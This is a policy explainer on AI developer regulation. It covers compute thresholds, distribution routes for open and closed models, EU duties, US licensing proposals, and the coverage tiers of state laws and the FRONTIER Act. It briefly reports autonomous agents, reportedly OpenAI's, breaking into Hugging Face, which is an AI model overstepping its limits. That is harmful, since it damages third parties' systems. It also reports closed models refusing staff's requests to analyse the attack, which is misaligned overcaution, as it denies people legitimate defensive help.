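# Disclosure and safety duties for AI developers, and the distribution routes they leave out

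## How AI models reach their users and what the rules ask of developers

Governments place legal duties on organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some duties require developers to publish or report information, such as a summary of a model's training data. Others require them to test models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, or protect models from theft. Most of these rules apply to a small group of developers, usually those that build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Laws tend to define this group by how much computing power the developers used to train their models.

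When a rule applies to only a few large developers, users may still be able to download a model of similar ability for free, buy one from a company that had no part in making it, or get one from a developer abroad. How well the rule works therefore depends partly on how models reach users.

### Weights and computing power

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the network does better next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training (pre-training) uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of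 dollars.

Copying a trained model costs much less than training one. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help, though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the very largest models still takes a lot of hardware and expertise.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the terms of use. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, though people often call their models "open source".

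A model's abilities are hard to judge in advance, so lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as a stand-in. Toh and Jain (2026) call this measure coarse in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, though a developer can estimate it before training starts. Two figures recur in legal texts: 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶, in a 2023 US executive order.

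The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out in July of that year, two weeks before the EU's duties for such models took effect. In them the European Commission (2025) offers two ways to count. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak number of operations each can perform per second, and U the average share of that peak in actual use. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of existing models, has a worked case. The developers ran 128 chips for 1,021,968 seconds, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 85% use:

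128 × 1,021,968 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.85 ≈ 2.5 × 10²³

That is just under twelve days. At the same rate, those chips would take about sixteen months to reach 10²⁵ operations and about thirteen years to reach 10²⁶.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, the total number of operations, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way.

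The Commission's general rule is that the total includes all computing that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the computing used to test the model.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that computing used for fine-tuning probably counts towards the EU's compute threshold, whereas the US order did not specify whether it counts.

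Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more powerful one, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can serve as teacher. Some researchers have distilled models using as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities quickly and cheaply. It also makes training compute a less reliable measure of ability. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total, so a student can be much more capable than that total suggests.

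Distillation also causes friction between the United States and China. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more American open-weight releases, reports the accusation in its proposal *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If the accusation is right, abilities that Anthropic offered only as a service became part of a downloadable model without anyone copying Anthropic's weights.

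### Seven routes to the user

The European Commission gives nine examples of how a model can enter the EU market. They include a chatbot, a mobile app, a cloud service, a download from a public site, a copy on a customer's own machines, and an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The Commission wrote the list to settle when a developer's duties begin. Once a model is on the market, who can still act depends on who holds the weights and runs the machines.

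| Distribution route | Who can monitor use | Who can correct the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer, for all users at once | The developer |
| Cloud reseller of a closed model | The reseller, and the developer as far as their contract allows | The developer, with the reseller's cooperation | Either firm, for that service |
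| Download of open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; the developer can only offer a new version | Nobody, for copies already made |
| Third-party host of an open-weight model | The host, for its own customers | The host, for its own service | The host, for its own service |
| Modified copy of downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | The modifier, or anyone who alters it again | Nobody, once others have copied it |
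| Stolen or leaked copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Nobody, unless the authorities recover every copy |
| Use inside the developer's own company | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A developer that runs its own service can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that developers can "in theory" block malicious users, a fair qualification because a developer must first notice them. Tse and colleagues also point out that providers of closed models can see only a limited part of what their customers go on to do.

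Cloud resellers offer a developer's closed model from their own data centres. Their contract with the developer then determines who controls the model, and outsiders can rarely tell which firm keeps the usage records. If the developer instead installs a copy on a customer's machines, it may need the customer's cooperation each time it corrects the model.

Publishing weights is irreversible. Model hubs, the sites where people download weights, can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does not stop a determined person who has kept a copy or finds one elsewhere. The operator of a service can push a fix to every user, but people who run their own copies have to choose to install it, and Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that they will.

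That independence is also a reason people want open weights. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute, and the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on the company's own servers.

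Third-party hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks run other developers' open-weight models and sell access to them. A host has much the same powers over its customers as a closed developer has over its own. But several hosts may offer the same weights, and a customer banned by one can go to another or run the model independently.

Modifiers fine-tune a downloaded model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to tools so that it can act on its own. They can then upload the result for other people to alter again. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 such derivatives on Hugging Face of the Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Toh and Jain point out that the developer's test results for the original model may not hold for its derivatives. When a customer instead fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, the altered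 model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can filter the training data for malicious content. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) drew this contrast early on.

A stolen closed model would enter circulation without any of the preparation that a careful developer makes before an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

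When a developer uses a model inside its own company, it has full control and outsiders can see very little. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer's own systems can also harm outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, turned out to be OpenAI's.

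### Disclosure duties and safety duties

A disclosure duty requires developers to tell the public, a regulator or a user something. For example, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A safety duty requires developers to assess or reduce a risk. Under Article 55, for example, developers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess the large-scale harms their models could cause and take steps to limit them.

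Along with its safety duties, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, which is a disclosure duty. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as such an incident.

The two kinds of duty depend on the distribution route to different degrees. A developer can write a training summary or test a model before release whether it intends to sell access or give the weights away, but monitoring and correcting the model after release require control over the running copy. Tse and colleagues found that many procedures in an earlier framework for frontier models, written by the Chinese organisations Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, rely on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

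Government powers are limited in the same way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer recall a model from the market. A recall ends access to a model behind an API. It can also stop the developer from distributing an open-weight model, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

### The question, and four purposes

A rule that binds only some developers or distribution routes may work almost as well as a complete one if the dangerous abilities exist only in the models it covers, but it may be far less effective if users who want to avoid it can get a comparable model elsewhere. Governments are already choosing which models to cover. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Jensen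 Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Companies on both sides of that debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from access to closed models.

The answer may also depend on a rule's purpose. Many rules aim to prevent misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as attacking computer systems or developing a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

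Preventing loss of control is a separate purpose. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and it can happen without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Its evidence ended in December 2025, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The distinction between loss of control and misuse matters for distribution routes because Tse and colleagues consider misuse a major concern but found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

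Rules also inform the public. Outsiders know little about how developers train, test and protect most advanced models. Without that knowledge, customers and legislators cannot check a developer's claims.

The fourth purpose is learning from incidents. Regulators and other developers can respond to a failure or an attack only if someone reports it. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, promising to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

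## What it means for an AI developer to be licensed

Governments license banks, drug makers and nuclear power plants, and since 2023 some American politicians and AI companies have wanted them to license AI developers too. In this debate, "licensing" has meant at least five different things, and only some would let a government keep a model from users.

### Five meanings of the word

A licence to operate is government permission that a firm needs to develop or release a model. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed one in October 2026, called the National AI Charter Act. She modelled it on the oversight of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Smaller companies would apply to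 a new federal authority, and every company would have to seek reapproval after ten years.

Clearance is narrower than a license because it covers the release of one model, and the developer has to return to the government for the next. OpenAI went through clearance for GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, although no law required it to wait for an answer. Some senators want to write a related power into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop releases it considers unsafe. Unlike a clearance requirement, a blocking power of this kind lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval, unless the government objects.

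With registration, or filing, a developer only has to tell an authority about itself or its model. The EU's AI Act works this way for the largest models. A developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks but does not need its permission to release the model. Filing comes close to licensing if the authority can refuse the papers, which makes China's filing system for public AI services hard to classify.

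Some proposals would license auditors rather than developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill under which licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" would audit large developers twice a year. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, stresses that this is not a system of pre-market review or licensing, because no federal agency could veto a release. The two later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have a new under secretary of commerce license the assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft circulated by Anthropic, under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal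 judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

A release licence is the set of private terms under which a developer lets others use its model's weights, and it involves no government permission. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, lets most people use and alter them for free but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta can sue a company that breaks the terms. A news report that calls a model "licensed" may mean only that it was released under private terms like these, and the developer may never have dealt with a regulator.

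### Proposals for a licence since 2023

OpenAI was an early advocate of government licences. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, places the company's position in a year when safety was a priority for many policymakers and developers. A requirement based on capability and release would cover a sufficiently capable open-weight model, since publishing weights is a form of release.

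In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Summaries differ on whether the body could have turned an applicant down. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) said that companies would have to register with the body. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which endorsed the idea, said that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have to apply for and receive a licence. The AI rules database AGORA, in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), lists risk management and oversight audits among the requirements, which fits a licence better than a register.

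The framework's licence applied to development, so a company would have needed it before deciding whether to sell access or publish the weights. In principle, the licence therefore covered open-weight developers, though a framework of this sort has no legal definitions that would confirm this.

The same senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is more precise and requires less. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. A developer that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to cooperate with the tests but not pass them, so the bill does not itself create a licence. It could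 lead to one, because within 360 days of enactment the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes licensing requirements.

The 2025 bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, expressly covers open weights. It defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, and its covered developers include anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. Someone who fine-tuned a large enough downloaded model and uploaded the result could therefore have the same duties as the company that first trained it. The bill would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it was.

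Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on the bill after the Hugging Face intrusion. In a letter to congressional leaders, which Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election.

Calls for licensing went further that autumn. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and to pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and a further approval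 before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill thus combines a revocable licence to operate with clearance of each model. Publishing weights is a form of distribution, so it would presumably need authorisation. The department could also order companies to disable a dangerous system, but such an order would not reach downloaded copies, and neither would an EU recall.

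Jayapal's charter would apply to the company. An American firm that publishes weights would need one if it counted as an "AI company", a term her framework does not define. A foreign developer with no American business might not need one, even if Americans downloaded its weights. She also proposes federal approval of high-risk systems before release but does not explain how this would work for a model that anyone can copy.

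An October essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, proposed that Congress let frontier developers offer shares to the public only if they held a federal licence, which would require independent evaluation, insurance and a power to pause training. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta, would need the same licence for their frontier work. This would cover Meta's open-weight releases as well as its closed ones if they counted as frontier work, but a privately held developer with no plans to go public could publish weights without a licence.

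### Whether the United States already licenses models in practice

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to influence which models developers could release and when. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this was already licensing. The Center conceded that no single step created such a system and based its argument on the sequence of steps.

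1. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the administration became concerned.
2. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models before release.
3. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both.
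4. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, at the government's request.
5. In early July the administration agreed to a public launch.
6. In early August it reportedly completed the review framework and declined to publish it.

By this point, the think tank argues, the president was setting the standards for new models and deciding who got early access and when the public could use them, all without explicit authority from Congress. The argument rests mainly on the export controls, because a company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market has reason to treat the government's next request as an order.

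The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. About 20 companies got the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

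Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing those companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to approve customers first, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also objected there to making such a process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

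Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026). On 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given its approval (*Scoop*, 2026). The public launch was on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview.

The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is harder to establish. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but it cites no statement from OpenAI saying so, and OpenAI called its participation voluntary. The source who spoke to Axios in June also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the cooperation did not begin with the export controls. Still, the request changed what OpenAI did. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch, and he called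 the limited preview "bad news".

Some on the other side of politics share the Center for American Progress's criticism. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one. Critics fear that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies and punish others. The Center still wants the government to be able to restrict models, including open-weight ones, and asks Congress to grant that power temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

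### The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409

The executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) appears to rule out licensing. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The Center for American Progress believes the administration's later conduct starkly contradicts it.

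Legally, the clause only keeps officials from treating section 3, which sets up the voluntary review, as a source of power to require licences. It does not bar the government from restricting models under other laws. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, and the Commerce Department's export controls came from outside the order. Section 5 also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the clause alone.

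The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order stops short of formal licensing or preclearance. It also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A developer that can lawfully decline does not need a licence, even if it expects declining to hurt it in other ways.

The think tank is right that the government gained influence over a release, but "licensing" overstates what the GPT-5.6 case shows. The administration informally cleared one model, and OpenAI did not need permission to stay in business or to train the next one. The administration's review also excludes open-weight models.

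### What was in force by late 2026

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to hold a licence. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring listed the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill among the proposals awaiting the next Congress. The firm thought the scope and timing of any law were uncertain because different parties would control Congress and the White House. Jayapal's charter was still a framework without a bill when Broadband Breakfast described it on 28 November.

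American states have chosen tools other than licensing. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic harm, and Illinois's S.B. 315 also requires outside audits. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while laws closer to existing industry practice had passed. In the EU, developers of the largest models must notify the Commission, and in China, providers of public AI services must file with the authorities. Open-weight models come with private release licences wherever people download them.

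An American developer needs no federal AI licence to publish its model weights. Whether it has any disclosure or safety duties depends mostly on its size and how much computing power it used.

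## Which developers are bound by size and computing power

American laws on frontier AI determine which developers they cover by how much computing power went into a model and how much money the developer earns or spends. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and a bill before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal one. Under California's law and the federal bill, a developer that publishes its model weights has almost the same duties as a developer of the same size that keeps them private.

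### The state laws

California's SB 53 set the pattern of defining covered developers by computing power and revenue. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

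SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe. The law treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

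The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for large developers at $100 million in spending on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, which replaced that test with California's combination of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days.

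Illinois had passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Utah bill with California's two thresholds failed the same year. The White House had called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A weakness of a revenue test is that an AI company can spend billions on training before it sells much. In California, such a developer must publish transparency reports but does not need a framework.

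### The federal bill's three tiers

The June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also relied on revenue, placing duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lowered the revenue figure and added a test based on spending. It has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the one below it.

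| Law or tier | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, large | The same, with over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
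| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations; large developers have over $500 million annual revenue | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and register with a state office; incident reports are due within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Disclose precautions against catastrophic harm; undergo outside audits | Passed by early June 2026 |
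| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical incidents within 72 hours | From enactment; the reporting channel opens within 180 days |
| FRONTIER Act, large | The same, with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
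| FRONTIER Act, very large | The same, with over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months | One year after the government licenses the first assessor, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

The federal revenue threshold covers three years, compared with one for California's, so a developer can exceed the federal threshold with average revenue of less than $17 million a year. AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Both figures include the developer's affiliates. The three-year period moves forward on the first day of each month, so a growing company can enter a higher tier partway through a year.

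The second condition, based on spending, was meant to protect small companies. In its announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented it as a way to let "smaller innovators" build products without unnecessary federal red tape. The condition also covers some companies that California's revenue test misses, such as a laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $1 billion.

The upper tiers have two kinds of outside review. The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether it followed its own framework, however strict or lax. For a very large developer, an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer must respond in writing to the assessor's recommendations within two weeks. The bill itself does not make rejecting a recommendation an offence,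 but the department's regulations could require corrective action.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current statement of its owners, offices and contacts and paid a fee. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one, because the bill does not expressly give the department power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

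The thresholds would be hard to keep up to date. The US House of Representatives text lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the computing, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but not lower them. The under secretary must take better algorithms and hardware into account, yet those improvements tend to let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. If a future model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations had dangerous abilities, only Congress could bring it within the definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Its recommendations could raise or lower the thresholds, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

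### How the definitions treat published weights

None of the three tiers depends on how a developer distributes its model. The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which the bill defines as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Selling access through an API fits the definition because customers can use the model. Posting weights on a model hub fits even more clearly because anyone who downloads them can also copy and modify the model. SB 53's definition has the same four terms, so the federal drafters kept California's approach.

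Giving a third party a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore send weights to an outside testing laboratory under this exception. The exception would not cover a general public download, even if some people downloaded the model to test it.

Publishing the weights of a model that is already on sale can create a new duty. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, along with adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model. A release counts only if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model and calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the detailed criteria. Releasing the weights of a model above 10²⁶ operations would very likely meet them, since the developer cannot undo the release.

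In two places, though, the bill's effect depends on the distribution route. A large developer's framework must explain how it protects "nonpublic" model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. That duty does not cover weights the developer has published. The bill also makes unauthorised access to weights a critical safety incident, which excludes downloads the developer has invited.

The other difference is that the secretary of commerce would have emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with every day counted separately, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial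 part on its outputs.

As written, this covers most of what people do with open weights. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A hobbyist who downloaded the model months earlier and has no connection with the developer is probably not bound, so an emergency order would have much the same limit as an EU recall.

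### Four developers

#### A large company that publishes weights

Suppose a company has earned $60 billion over the past three years, spent $30 billion on AI and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It is a very large frontier developer whatever it does with the weights. If it releases the weights on the first day, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. If it sells access first and releases the weights six months later, it probably must publish a second report. In both cases it needs a framework, a yearly audit and a licensed assessor.

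Suppose the same company also publishes a smaller model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is not a frontier model under the bill, so the company does not have to produce a transparency report for it or include it in the framework. A developer's duties depend on its size, but most of them apply only to its frontier models. A company can therefore keep its largest model closed and give away smaller ones that the rules do not cover.

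#### A start-up with $30 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending

If both figures cover the past 36 months, the start-up has spent twice the amount required to count as a large developer, but its revenue is $20 million too low. It is then an ordinary frontier developer, provided it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If it instead earns $30 million a year for three years, its revenue totals $90 million and it counts as a large developer. In California, it is not a large developer in either case.

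As an ordinary frontier developer, the start-up must publish a transparency report and disclose incidents, and the government can issue an emergency order against it. It does not need a framework, an audit or registration. The framework exemption matters most, because the transparency report has to include risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", and a developer without a framework may have no such assessments to include. It could publish the weights of a model as powerful as a market leader's, along with a report that lists languages, intended uses and a contact address but contains little about the model's dangers.

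The revenue condition causes this result. A start-up that gives its model away may have little revenue because it publishes weights, while a rival that sells access to a similar model moves into the higher tier. The bill does not exempt open-weight developers, but a revenue test can favour them in practice. This advantage is limited, because revenue from any source counts and investors who put in $2 billion will usually expect the company to earn some.

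#### A university

A university would first need enough computing power. With the same type of chip and rate of use as in the Thomson project, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.85) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

That is about 14.5 million chip-hours, or 90 days on about 6,700 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $44 million. At 40% utilization, which is more typical, it would cost about $93 million. Few universities could pay for this alone, though a well-funded consortium might.

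The federal bill has no academic exemption, so such a university would be a frontier developer if it operates in interstate or foreign commerce. An institution that recruits students and sells services across state lines very likely does. The university would not be a large developer, because a training run of $93 million leaves it far below $1 billion in AI spending, even though a private university with a hospital may take in $5 billion a year and easily pass the revenue test. Its tier would be the same whether it posted the weights online or kept them on campus.

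California's SB 53 counts gross revenue from every source, so tuition and hospital fees could make the same university a large frontier developer with a duty to publish a framework. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research.

#### Moonshot AI

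Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models and publishes their weights. The White House science adviser accused the company of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable.

The US House of Representatives text does not exempt foreign companies. It defines a frontier developer as any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, and foreign commerce includes trade between the United States and China. Moonshot easily fits that description if it sells API access to American customers, but it would have a stronger argument that it doesn't if it only posted free weights on an American model hub.

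Coverage then depends on how much computing went into K3. Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, Kimi K2, allows an estimate for comparison. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

This is about 3% of the computing a model needs to count as a frontier model. The bill's definition does not mention the computing that went into a teacher model, and the European Commission leaves it out of its count. If the accusation of distillation is right, K3 could therefore rival covered models and still fall outside the law.

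If K3 did pass 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot would owe at least a transparency report and incident reports. Its tier would depend on its accounts and on how the bill is read, because AI spending counts only if the developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Moonshot could argue that salaries in Beijing and computing bought from Chinese suppliers are domestic Chinese spending and do not count towards the $1 billion. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors, but its much larger revenue would count only if the two companies were affiliates, which requires control.

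These duties would be hard to enforce against Moonshot. The attorney general could sue the company for up to $1 million per violation per day, but collecting the money would be difficult if it kept few assets in the United States. An auditor would need access to staff and records in China, and American officials could not get that access without cooperation from Moonshot and probably from the Chinese government.

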